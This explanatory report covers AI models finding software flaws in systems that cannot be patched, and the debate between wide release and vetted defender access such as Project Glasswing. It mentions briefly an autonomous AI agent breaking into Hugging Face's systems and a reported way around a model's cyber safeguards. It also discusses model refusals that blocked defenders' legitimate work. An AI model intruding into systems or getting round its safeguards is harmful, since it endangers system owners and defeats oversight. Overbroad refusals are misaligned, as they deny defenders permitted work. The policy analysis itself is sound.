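# AI vulnerability discovery against systems that cannot be patched

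## Why some systems cannot be patched, and what AI changes

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models to find flaws in software and hardware that an attacker could exploit. For decades, a small number of human specialists did this work slowly. In 2026, AI models began doing much of it within hours and at low cost, and software makers have since fixed hundreds of flaws that the models found.

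Some systems cannot be patched. The developers of a blockchain program may have built in no way to change it. A hospital scanner may run only on software that its manufacturer has tested, and the company that made a factory's control equipment may no longer exist. An attacker can use a newly found flaw in such a system at once, while the owner has no patch to install. This raises the question of whether AI developers, researchers and governments should handle AI tools that find flaws, or the flaws themselves, differently when nobody can repair the target.

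A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. An *exploit* is a working way to use a vulnerability to cause an effect, such as reading a private file. Finding a vulnerability can be much easier than exploiting it. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had just found in the Firefox web browser. In several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, it succeeded twice, and only in a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote working exploits 181 times on a Firefox test where Opus 4.6 had managed two, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European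 Union's institutions.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it or have only just learned of it. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, usually delivered as an update. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and tells the public only after a fix is available or a deadline has passed.

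### One flaw, from discovery to installation

One of the Firefox flaws shows the process working as intended. About twenty minutes into a two-week search in January 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in how the browser managed memory. An Anthropic researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate machine, and two colleagues confirmed it again. They then filed a report with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and attached a description and a candidate patch that the model had written and the team had checked.

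Mozilla's engineers reproduced the problem from the test case in the report. They began adding fixes to the code "within hours" (Mozilla, *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*). The repaired version, Firefox 148, came out on 24 February (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Most users then had nothing to do, because the browser's regular automatic updates include such improvements (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1*, 2026). Because some people update late, Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

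After a vulnerability is discovered, it must be reported and fixed, and the fix must be released and installed. The danger ends only with installation. Firefox is about the most favourable case. Mozilla still exists, can be reached and, according to Axios, is well resourced compared with many open-source projects. It can also update hundreds of millions of machines remotely. Even so, a batch of 112 reports from Anthropic led Mozilla to bring in several engineering teams and treat the influx as a kind of incident.

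### Where the chain breaks

An *unpatchable system* is one with a flaw that no software update can remove soon enough to matter, for technical, regulatory, operational or ownership reasons. Patching can fail at almost any step.

Some smart contracts are designed so that their code cannot be changed once deployed. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies) that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Immutable code appeals to users partly because they can read the rules and know that nobody will alter them later. It also means that developers cannot apply a fix to the deployed contract, even when someone has reported a flaw and written a good fix. They can publish a corrected contract at a new address, but the assets stay in the old one until someone moves them.

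Many developers therefore build *upgradeable* contracts. *USCSA* (Li and Li, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, which splits the program in two. Users call a proxy contract, whose address never changes, and the proxy forwards each request to a separate logic contract that contains the rules. To repair a flaw, whoever holds the upgrade right points the proxy at a new logic contract, leaving the code already deployed unchanged.

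Upgradeable contracts are easier to repair than immutable ones, but their users must trust whoever holds the upgrade right, because the holder can rewrite the rules for everybody, and so can a thief who steals that right. Upgrades can also introduce new flaws. Li and Li ran their analysis tool over 3,546 upgradeable contracts, and it flagged 4,872 flaws, rating about 28% of them as high-risk. In a sample of 500 contracts that the researchers checked by hand, roughly 8% of the tool's alarms were false. These figures don't show that upgradeable contracts are safer than immutable ones to begin with.

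Hardware can also make a system impossible to patch. Manufacturers write some of a chip's instructions into read-only memory at the factory, and no later update can overwrite them. *When a server patch means buying a new board* (2026), a practical guide from ai-today.org, gives an everyday example. A server component checks the manufacturer's digital signature before it accepts an update. If the manufacturer changes how it signs updates and the old check is built into the chip, the owner can download the fix but cannot install it without replacing the part.

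Medical devices are a more disputed case. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Martin Lee (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, discusses them together with other *operational technology*, meaning computers that run physical processes, such as pumps, valves and production lines. He writes that such systems are often certified for a defined set of software that nobody can easily alter. In the United States, this does not amount to a legal ban on patching medical devices. The FDA, which regulates these devices, states that manufacturers can always update a device for cybersecurity, and that it does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose.

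FDA requires manufacturers to validate every software change, including security fixes. A hospital may know that the operating system underneath a scanner has a flaw, and the maker of that operating system may have published a patch months ago. But DiMe Society, a digital-medicine organisation, advises hospitals against applying third-party patches without guidance from the device's manufacturer. The hospital is left waiting, and how long depends on the manufacturer's diligence. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, companies that seek to market new connected devices have had to submit cybersecurity information since 29 March 2023, including how they will make updates and patches available. Devices that reached hospitals earlier did not have to meet that requirement.

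An industrial plant may be unable to install a patch as soon as it is available. A *programmable logic controller*, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. Updating one generally means restarting it, which halts the machinery, so operators wait for a planned shutdown. The equipment is also old. WeLiveSecurity's *Cybersecurity for the long haul* notes that many plants depend on control systems that stay in service for many years, and McNamara's *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (2026) describes modern software running inside systems that date back three decades.

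The US government officially permits a version of this waiting. In June 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive that sorts flaws in federal civilian systems by urgency. The independent researcher Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, highlights the lowest tier, "fix on system upgrade", which lets an agency leave a flaw unrepaired until the affected machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, whenever that is.

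Finally, there may be nobody to write the patch. A maker that has gone out of business cannot receive a report, so coordinated disclosure fails at the first step. More often, the maker still exists but has ended support. Lee writes that the minority of machines still running Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, contributed to the WannaCry worm's disruption of Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Microsoft released an emergency patch for XP once the outbreak was under way. Unlike read-only memory, which nobody can change, the end of support is a business decision that a company can reverse.

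Several of these cases arise because the hardware outlasts its software. IO+'s *If the steel survives the code* (2026) describes a supermarket that lost €100,000 worth of food when its cooling systems suddenly set the temperature to 50 degrees. The equipment was in top mechanical condition and could easily have run for another fifteen years, but the software could not.

### How long a repair takes

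"Unpatchable" is a matter of degree, and refrigeration systems fall in the middle of the range. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers turned off the cooling in hundreds of French supermarkets. Danfoss, which made the controllers, had already published fixes, but these had reportedly not reached the older units that the attackers targeted, according to *The Pain in the Cold Chain* (Logan, 2026). Logan works for Finite State, which sells security analysis of device software and so has an interest in this conclusion. Still, Logan describes a specific obstacle, which is that operators found it hard to get existing patches from the manufacturer onto their machines.

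Set beside a browser, an ordinary office network and an immutable contract, the controllers come third.

| Case | What has to happen once a fix exists | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox browser | The browser updates itself | Three to eight weeks from discovery to release |
| Software in a large organisation | Staff test the patch, stage it and plan how to undo it | Typically 30 to 60 days per patch cycle (CERT-EU) |
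| Refrigeration controllers in shops | Operators get the update onto each unit in the field | Months (Logan) |
| Smart contract without an upgrade mechanism | Nothing can happen to the contract itself | Never |

The times in the table are measured from different starting points, so the table shows only the order of the systems. Medical devices range in the ranking from near the office network, for a recent model from an attentive manufacturer, to the bottom, for an old model whose manufacturer no longer exists.

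Owners often leave flaws unfixed even in systems they could patch. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which tracked the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. These flaws most deserve attention, but organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share left entirely untouched grew from 12% to 16%.

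Attackers set "the time that matters" in the definition of an unpatchable system, and that time has shortened. CERT-EU quotes Google's estimate that in 2018 attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The latest estimate is minus seven days, which means that exploitation now begins, on average, a week before the patch comes out. The average only includes flaws that were exploited, so it overstates the danger of a typical flaw. Even so, some systems have become unpatchable because attackers now move sooner. An organisation that needs 43 days to install a patch would have been ahead of the average attacker in 2018 but is well behind today, even though it is no slower.

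### What cheap discovery changes

Old and obscure systems have carried serious flaws for decades, and most have come to no harm, partly because hardly anyone able to find the flaws was looking for them.

Thomas and Erin Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), credit this safety to "a scarcity of elite attention". They argue that finding a usable flaw took rare expertise and tedious study, so the few people who could do it went where the reward was greatest, above all to web browsers. Breaking into a regional bank's printers or a hospital chain's routers might earn a ransom, but far less than a reliable browser exploit was worth, so the best people did not bother. Owners of such equipment, knowingly or not, relied on this when they estimated how much security they needed. If a machine can supply the attention for next to nothing, attackers no longer have to choose, and the owners'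 estimates no longer hold. The Ptaceks worry less about browsers and phones, which have expert staff and update themselves, than about equipment that someone has to drive to and patch by hand.

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala has made the same point in economic terms. As Sistany summarises it, most software was protected by the scarcity of expert time rather than by any technical barrier, and automation removes that protection.

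There is decent evidence that time, not difficulty, was the limit. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found. Of the flaws Mozilla chose to make public, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, even though specialists had been examining the code for two decades. Code that no specialist has ever examined probably contains more flaws, though this is an inference and nobody has counted.

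In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher recalls finding a flaw in a widely used security tool in 1996, a discovery that "depended on one person reading the right code". An AI system now does the same work unattended, which has lowered the price. CERT-EU reports that in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven automated systems analyzed 54 million lines of code in four hours at an average cost of about $152 per task. They found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones.

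Makers of obscure devices do not publish the source code, which used to give the devices some further protection. That protection also looks weak now. Finite State gave its AI agents the compiled software of a Danfoss refrigeration controller and withheld what was publicly known about its weaknesses. Within hours, Logan writes, the agents had found two of the three flaws that human researchers had disclosed earlier. One product and three flaws make a small sample, and the vendor, Finite State, chose it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects that AI tools will soon be able to find flaws in commercial products generally without the source code, and he considers the software in connected devices particularly vulnerable.

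Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and at the payments company Stripe, told Resilient Cyber that cheap discovery changes far less than the headlines suggest, because companies already have more vulnerabilities than they can deal with. The Verizon figures support his view, at least for companies of that sort. Adding to a long list of known flaws awaiting repair changes little, and WannaCry itself used a flaw that was already public. The argument is weaker for an old controller or a forgotten contract that has no such list because nobody ever examined it. Such a system may be safe in practice only until someone finds its first flaw.

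The same distinction limits the optimistic view of the current flood of discoveries. CERT-EU attributes the flood to decades of underinvestment and considers it painful now but healthy in the long run: "Every vulnerability found and fixed is a door permanently closed." That benefit depends on the fix. In an unpatchable system, discovery reveals a way in that is never closed. Chlipala treats old systems as a remaining difficulty on the way to better software. Sistany considers them the larger part of the problem, because the new defences work on code that is still being developed, and most of the software now running the world is not. Attackers can use cheap discovery immediately, whereas replacing old systems takes about a decade.

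### What one could restrict

An owner who cannot patch a flawed system may still be able to use a *compensating control*, a protection placed around the system that leaves the flaw in place, such as isolating the system or filtering its traffic. The title of Zorz's (2026) article on hospital security sums up the idea fairly: *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*. Sistany reasonably refuses to count such measures as repairs, because the flaw is exposed again as soon as the protection lapses.

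Everyone else has to decide what to do about discovery itself, which could be restricted at three points. The first is the model, whose developer can limit access. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly. According to CERT-EU, it instead gave the model to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure. Such a limit works only while no comparable tool is freely available. The researcher on the APNIC blog reproduced one of Mythos Preview's findings with several other models, including an *open-weight* one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw access.

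A developer could instead leave the model open to all but restrict its use on certain targets, for instance by refusing or vetting requests that concern industrial controllers or contracts that hold other people's money. A third option is to restrict disclosure of the findings, whatever tool produced them. The finder would tell the owner of an unpatchable system but keep the details from the public for longer than the usual deadline, perhaps indefinitely. The alternative to all three is to leave tools and findings unrestricted and focus on isolating or replacing the systems.

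The question is whether any of these rules should be different for a flaw that no update can remove in time. The case for finding and reporting an ordinary flaw is strong because a report leads to a repair. Without a repair, knowing about the flaw is useful only if the owner can respond in another way, such as by disconnecting the system from the network, moving the assets or buying a replacement. The case also depends on whether attackers would find the flaw themselves, since keeping it secret helps only if they would not.

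## The case for wide release

The case for making bug-finding models widely available became a public campaign in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against cyber misuse, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to vetted organisations. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers, saying it could not otherwise comply. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government lifted the controls by early July.

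Supporters of wide release want different things. Stamos was defending a model with safeguards. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn a demonstrated flaw into a fully automated attack. Katie Moussouris co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, and her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities. She calls for "broad defender access as fast as we can" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Others defend open-weight models, which attackers can also use. The full case for general release combines their arguments and rests on four premises.

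### Attackers will have equal tools anyway

Stamos's letter, as quoted in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable*, called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 had abilities similar to those that had alarmed the government. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial-security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting access "does not reduce cyber risk", because only defenders obey the policy.

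CERT-EU staff built an automated security tester from publicly available models, and it consistently found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications. They concluded that any well-resourced adversary could do the same.

Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are in tension, because if older and open models do the job nearly as well, defenders lose little when Fable disappears, and if Fable is indispensable, attackers without it are weaker. Advocates can answer that laws, contracts and safeguards bind only defenders. Moussouris saw this happen with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between states. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she recalls that its 2013 rules on "intrusion software" accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident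 response, and that experts spent years negotiating exemptions.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Andrew Ng, a prominent supporter of open models, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that the episode showed open models "make cyber defense easier". Hugging Face was more cautious. It advised defenders to keep a capable model ready but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

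Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion, not searching for flaws, but the example is relevant to unpatchable systems because their owners depend heavily on noticing and containing attacks. It also shows that an already available open-weight model was good enough for the investigation.

Attackers also differ in what they can afford to run. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open-weight models, roughly estimates in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He uses this to argue that an open release would not arm every teenager. It also suggests that many attackers don't yet have the best tools, even if open models are only months behind.

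These weaker attackers matter a great deal for old infrastructure. Governments with large hacking programmes could already break into water plants. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Joshua Corman (2026) warned that AI would add individuals and groups who seek money or influence and feel less bound than states by norms of restraint.

### The offensive overhang

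Withholding a tool from defenders creates an *offensive overhang* if attackers will eventually get an equivalent one. The overhang is the extra exposure that builds up while defenders go without the tool.

Suppose a new model could find 100 flaws in a product, and the product's maker could use it to fix ten a month. If the maker gets the model now and attackers get an equal one in six months, 40 flaws will remain for the attackers to find. If the developer withholds the model from the maker until then, all 100 will remain. The overhang is the 60-flaw difference, and it grows with each month the developer withholds the model.

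General release does not produce the better of these outcomes, because attackers get the model on the same day as the maker, when all 100 flaws are still there to find. The overhang argument therefore supports giving defenders the tool early. It supports giving it to everyone only if attackers already have an equal tool, or if nobody can reliably tell defenders from attackers. Advocates of differential access, who want to control who gets such models so that defenders benefit more, use the same argument to support vetted access.

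The sum also changes when the maker cannot fix anything, because 100 flaws then remain after six months whether or not the maker had the model. Early access helps only owners who can respond in some other way. Delay still has some value, since attackers without the tool will mount fewer attacks in the meantime. When Anthropic first held Mythos back, the open-source developer Simon Willison accepted this kind of reasoning in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

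Advocates of release can reply that no developer can delay attackers long enough. If comparable open models arrive within a year or so and replacing old equipment takes a decade, most of the equipment will still be in place when the delay ends. This is a good reason to start isolating and replacing systems now, but a weaker reason to release a model without the delay.

### Owners cannot act on flaws they do not know about

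Many owners do not know what software their equipment contains. Corman told Congress that flaws may lie in open-source libraries embedded in industrial products, and that these dependencies are poorly understood because the products predate requirements to list their components. When the volunteers who maintain a library publish a fix, plant operators may never learn that they need it.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that most of the code in old devices is secret and no longer has a maintainer. If the maker has gone, only outsiders can look for flaws. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* objects that safeguards in closed models can prevent people from finding and patching holes in other parties' systems. Those safeguards could therefore block anyone who tries to investigate an abandoned product.

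Restricted access can also limit who learns of the findings. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted users of Mythos Preview, at first worked under secrecy terms. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others." Anthropic then relaxed the terms, which it could do without releasing the model widely.

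An owner can often protect a system without knowing its specific flaws. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan advise putting fridges, thermostats and industrial controllers behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security. Their advice applies to the whole class of equipment. Corman's rule for utilities is similarly general: "If you can't afford to protect it, then you can't afford to connect it."

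Specific findings still help an owner with little money choose what to protect first. They also help with some compensating controls, since a filter that blocks a particular attack has to recognise it. CERT-EU recommends using AI to develop such controls while a patch is pending, and notes that shared security services can deploy filtering rules within hours.

The premise is much stronger for an immutable smart contract. Its developers cannot put it behind a firewall, because anyone may call it. Moving the assets out would protect them but effectively end the service, so few people would do it on a general suspicion, though they would if they knew of a specific flaw. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test of how well models exploit contracts, so that defenders could use it too. The Protos headline *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities*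 indicates that Anthropic's later public model was more restrictive. Such a refusal stops honest contract developers as well as thieves.

### A gate shuts out small owners first

By June 2026 Project Glasswing had about 200 members. According to Corman, the United States has roughly 148,000 water systems, about 53,000 of which serve the same community all year. Only about 420 of those 53,000 belong to the sector's centre for sharing security information, so a developer would struggle even to contact the rest. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* adds that over 97% of public water systems serve small or rural populations, and places the sector well below the "cyber poverty line", the level of money and knowledge needed for basic security.

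A developer that vets applicants will prefer organisations with a security team that can handle a dangerous tool. Moussouris expects that most of the organisations that need AI's help "will never qualify for Mythos access". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concedes much of this, saying that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need the most advanced tools. It also says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access to Mythos-level abilities.

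Corman testified that Glasswing had included "zero" vendors of industrial control systems. This is the best-known exclusion, but it looks like an oversight that Anthropic could correct. Several of these vendors are large, well-known companies that a developer could easily vet. *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the people choosing members "weren't thinking in those terms". Applications from the sector were already under way by then. The number of small utilities is stronger evidence for wide release because it is a lasting problem for any gate.

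General release would let those utilities use the model, but many could not do much with it because, according to Corman, their operators often have minimal cybersecurity training. More plausibly, a consultant, university group or volunteer would use it on their behalf, examining one common controller and warning every utility that owns it. Wide release makes this easier because they would not need anyone's permission.

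Developers could serve small owners in other ways. OpenAI has tried to vet on a larger scale, with identity checks for thousands of individual defenders. But an owner of an abandoned controller would particularly need to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber model can do this, but *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

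Anthropic lets security companies build Mythos into their products. Customers receive a specific result and cannot instruct the model themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives the example of a list of suggested patches, which is no use to someone who cannot install them. A product for unpatchable systems would have to recommend other measures, such as cutting specific connections.

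### A few companies should not decide

Even when restricted access is well run, a private company still chooses who may inspect software that everyone depends on. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argues, "That is not a choice a for-profit corporation should be allowed to make." Lambert considers it untenable for the security of international infrastructure to depend on one company. The June withdrawal gave these critics an example, because a single government order led to every customer losing access, including the defenders Anthropic had vetted.

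Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the same complaint about "single points of failure". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August, including Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Many signatories build or sell products based on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic did not sign, but replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

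This objection can support remedies short of general release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that its argument "doesn't necessarily mean" making such models widely available, and calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance and funded access for researchers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access concentrates power, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

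A developer that releases a model is also making a decision for other people. A hospital with an old scanner has no more say in that decision than in a decision to withhold the model. The developer can widen restricted access later if it proves too narrow, but, as the Microsoft letter acknowledges, it cannot recall open weights.

### When finding does not lead to fixing

Most advocates assume that defenders will repair the flaws they find. Stamos's letter refers to people who "find and fix flaws", and Moussouris describes defence as a loop of finding, fixing and testing. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk, then says that AI is giving defenders new ways "to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years". But systems in those places may never get a fix, and the case for release must then rest on defenders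 isolating them, taking them out of service or replacing them.

Moussouris makes one argument for wide release that does not depend on patches. "The bugs do not disappear because a model's guardrails made them harder to find," she writes. This is true, but a flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, so her argument holds only if attackers would find the flaw without the released model.

Another reply is that restricting access to models distracts from protecting the systems. The Stimson Center essay argues that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money from resilience, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. The essay doesn't show that access limits caused the proposed cut, and a government could both limit access and fund resilience.

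Release might also frighten owners into acting. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that boards and chief executives had begun asking about Mythos themselves, which she took as a sign that companies were treating security more seriously. Anthropic was still restricting the model at the time, so the announcement alone had some of this effect.

Lambert lists "What will never get fixed?" among his main uncertainties. He opposes a general ban on open models, but accepts that cyber abuse might make it "morally grey" to release open weights above some level of ability. Corman thinks AI may already be making the internet "too dangerous" for many water systems, at least for now. A utility that agrees can start disconnecting its pumps from the internet before it knows which flaw they contain.

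## The case for giving vetted defenders access first

Under *differential access*, a developer can give a powerful model to selected defenders before anyone else gets it. Supporters share the worry about an offensive overhang, but they argue that a developer can equip defenders such as hospitals without also equipping attackers. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running programmes based on this principle.

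### The framework

In 2025, researchers worked out a detailed framework for giving vetted defenders access first. They complained that developers usually based release decisions on the harm a capability could do, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Under their framework, some defenders nearly always get access, and how many depends on how dangerous the model is.

The least restrictive of the researchers' three approaches is to *promote access*. The developer spreads the capability widely, sometimes by publishing the model's weights, and may offer discounts or training to encourage defenders to use it. The researchers recommend this where open models can already do as much. Under *manage access*, the developer checks applicants and gives different users different abilities. Under *deny by default*, only a few defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and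 governments. The researchers reserve this for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, or that find and exploit flaws so quickly that coordinated disclosure stops working.

A developer picks an approach in six steps:

1. Measure what the model can do. The researchers suggest a seven-level scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area counts.
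2. Set a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source libraries.
3. Choose defenders who can serve that goal.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches.
5. Work out the policies, such as early access, prices and support.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

The researchers use capability as a stand-in for risk because real risk is hard to measure. None of the six steps directly tests whether anyone can repair the systems a defender looks after.

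To choose defenders, the developer considers how much depends on them and how well they could handle the tool. *Keystone defenders*, such as Apple, Microsoft and the big cloud companies, score high on both. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many power and water companies, matter a great deal but lack the staff to adopt AI tools. *Force multipliers* are independent researchers, bug hunters and universities, who have the skill but run nothing critical. Under this scheme, force multipliers would get access last and would probably be among the first to lose it if a model's abilities jump.

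Many owners of unpatchable equipment provide critical services but have limited cybersecurity capabilities. The researchers use energy companies as an example and doubt that most could use an advanced model in-house, because few have AI expertise and many deliberately keep their control systems disconnected from other networks. The researchers would rather equip the firms that serve these companies, such as equipment makers, security vendors and network-monitoring providers.

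In a comparison of five well-known attacks on infrastructure, the main weakness in every case was how people had set up the system, and software flaws played at most a secondary part. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, came through a remote connection that required only a password. An owner can correct a bad setting even when nobody can change the code, so AI tools that list devices and flag unexpected connections could help without a patch. However, all five attacks happened before AI made software flaws easy to find, and such flaws may matter more in future.

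The researchers give four example schemes. The table's right-hand column is an assessment of what each could do for an owner who cannot patch, and is not part of their proposal.

| Scheme | Who gets access | Use to an owner who cannot patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and security vendors, with government help to test and sell their products | Tools that spot intrusions and risky connections |
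| Authorisation for security researchers | Many vetted researchers, who get abilities that the developer blocks for other users | Warnings about products that nobody else examines |
| Rapid response force | A small circle of major technology and security companies, who look for flaws before releasing software | Little for equipment already in place |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Almost nobody; the model's holder tests other organisations' defences for them | A check on whether isolation works |

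Adversarial testing is for a model so dangerous that its holder, perhaps a government, will not share it. The holder could tell companies about flaws the model finds in their products, or simulate a hostile state's attack and report how far it got. Such exercises now take weeks or months, and few people have the skill to run them.

This suits unpatchable systems unusually well. If a report shows that an intruder could get from a utility's office network to its pumps, the utility can cut the connection even if nobody can repair the pumps' controllers. But the tester needs access to sensitive systems, and clients may fear that a government would keep the flaws for its own attacks. A private developer might charge more than the neediest clients can pay. The researchers add that the holder might limit what it discloses when a flaw is difficult to fix, which would protect other owners of the same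 product but leave them unaware of the danger.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's initial access policy was close to deny by default. Most of the launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, were keystone defenders, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could scan their own software and open-source code, examine compiled programs and rehearse attacks on their systems.

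On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, based in over 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had covered poorly. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. This condition is sensible because a thief could reach the model through a trusted user with weak security.

A successful attack on the code of any of the new members could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water company could not affect nearly that many, but an attack on the firm that makes its controllers might. Selecting members this way therefore favours organisations that write patches over those that wait for them. If a controller's maker has closed, there may be nobody eligible to examine the device.

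Glasswing's membership rules changed on 6 October, when Anthropic moved the members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. That program is larger than Glasswing and had been running on a smaller scale since the spring.

### What a defender has to prove

Anthropic's ordinary models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so the company runs a verification programme that gives verified users models that block less. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* currently sets out three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

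| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attack exercises and exploit development | Authorised attack exercises on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
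| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also confirm that it protects its accounts properly. From 15 December 2026, the lowest tier will require stronger login protection.

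Red Team Access requires evidence of skill as well as identity. For instance, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Every tier bans extortion, physical-world damage and mass destruction of data or devices. Approved users may work on their own organisation's systems, and independent researchers may look for flaws and report them through coordinated disclosure. Serving clients requires separate approval, and in a managed service only the security firm's staff may operate the model.

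Anthropic keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. The 2025 researchers expected monitoring to deter defenders, because the requests that would reveal misuse also contain details that defenders want to keep secret. This problem is worse for systems that cannot be patched. A hospital that asks a model about a flaw in an old scanner may leave a record of the flaw on someone else's servers, and the flaw will remain as long as the scanner does. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control.

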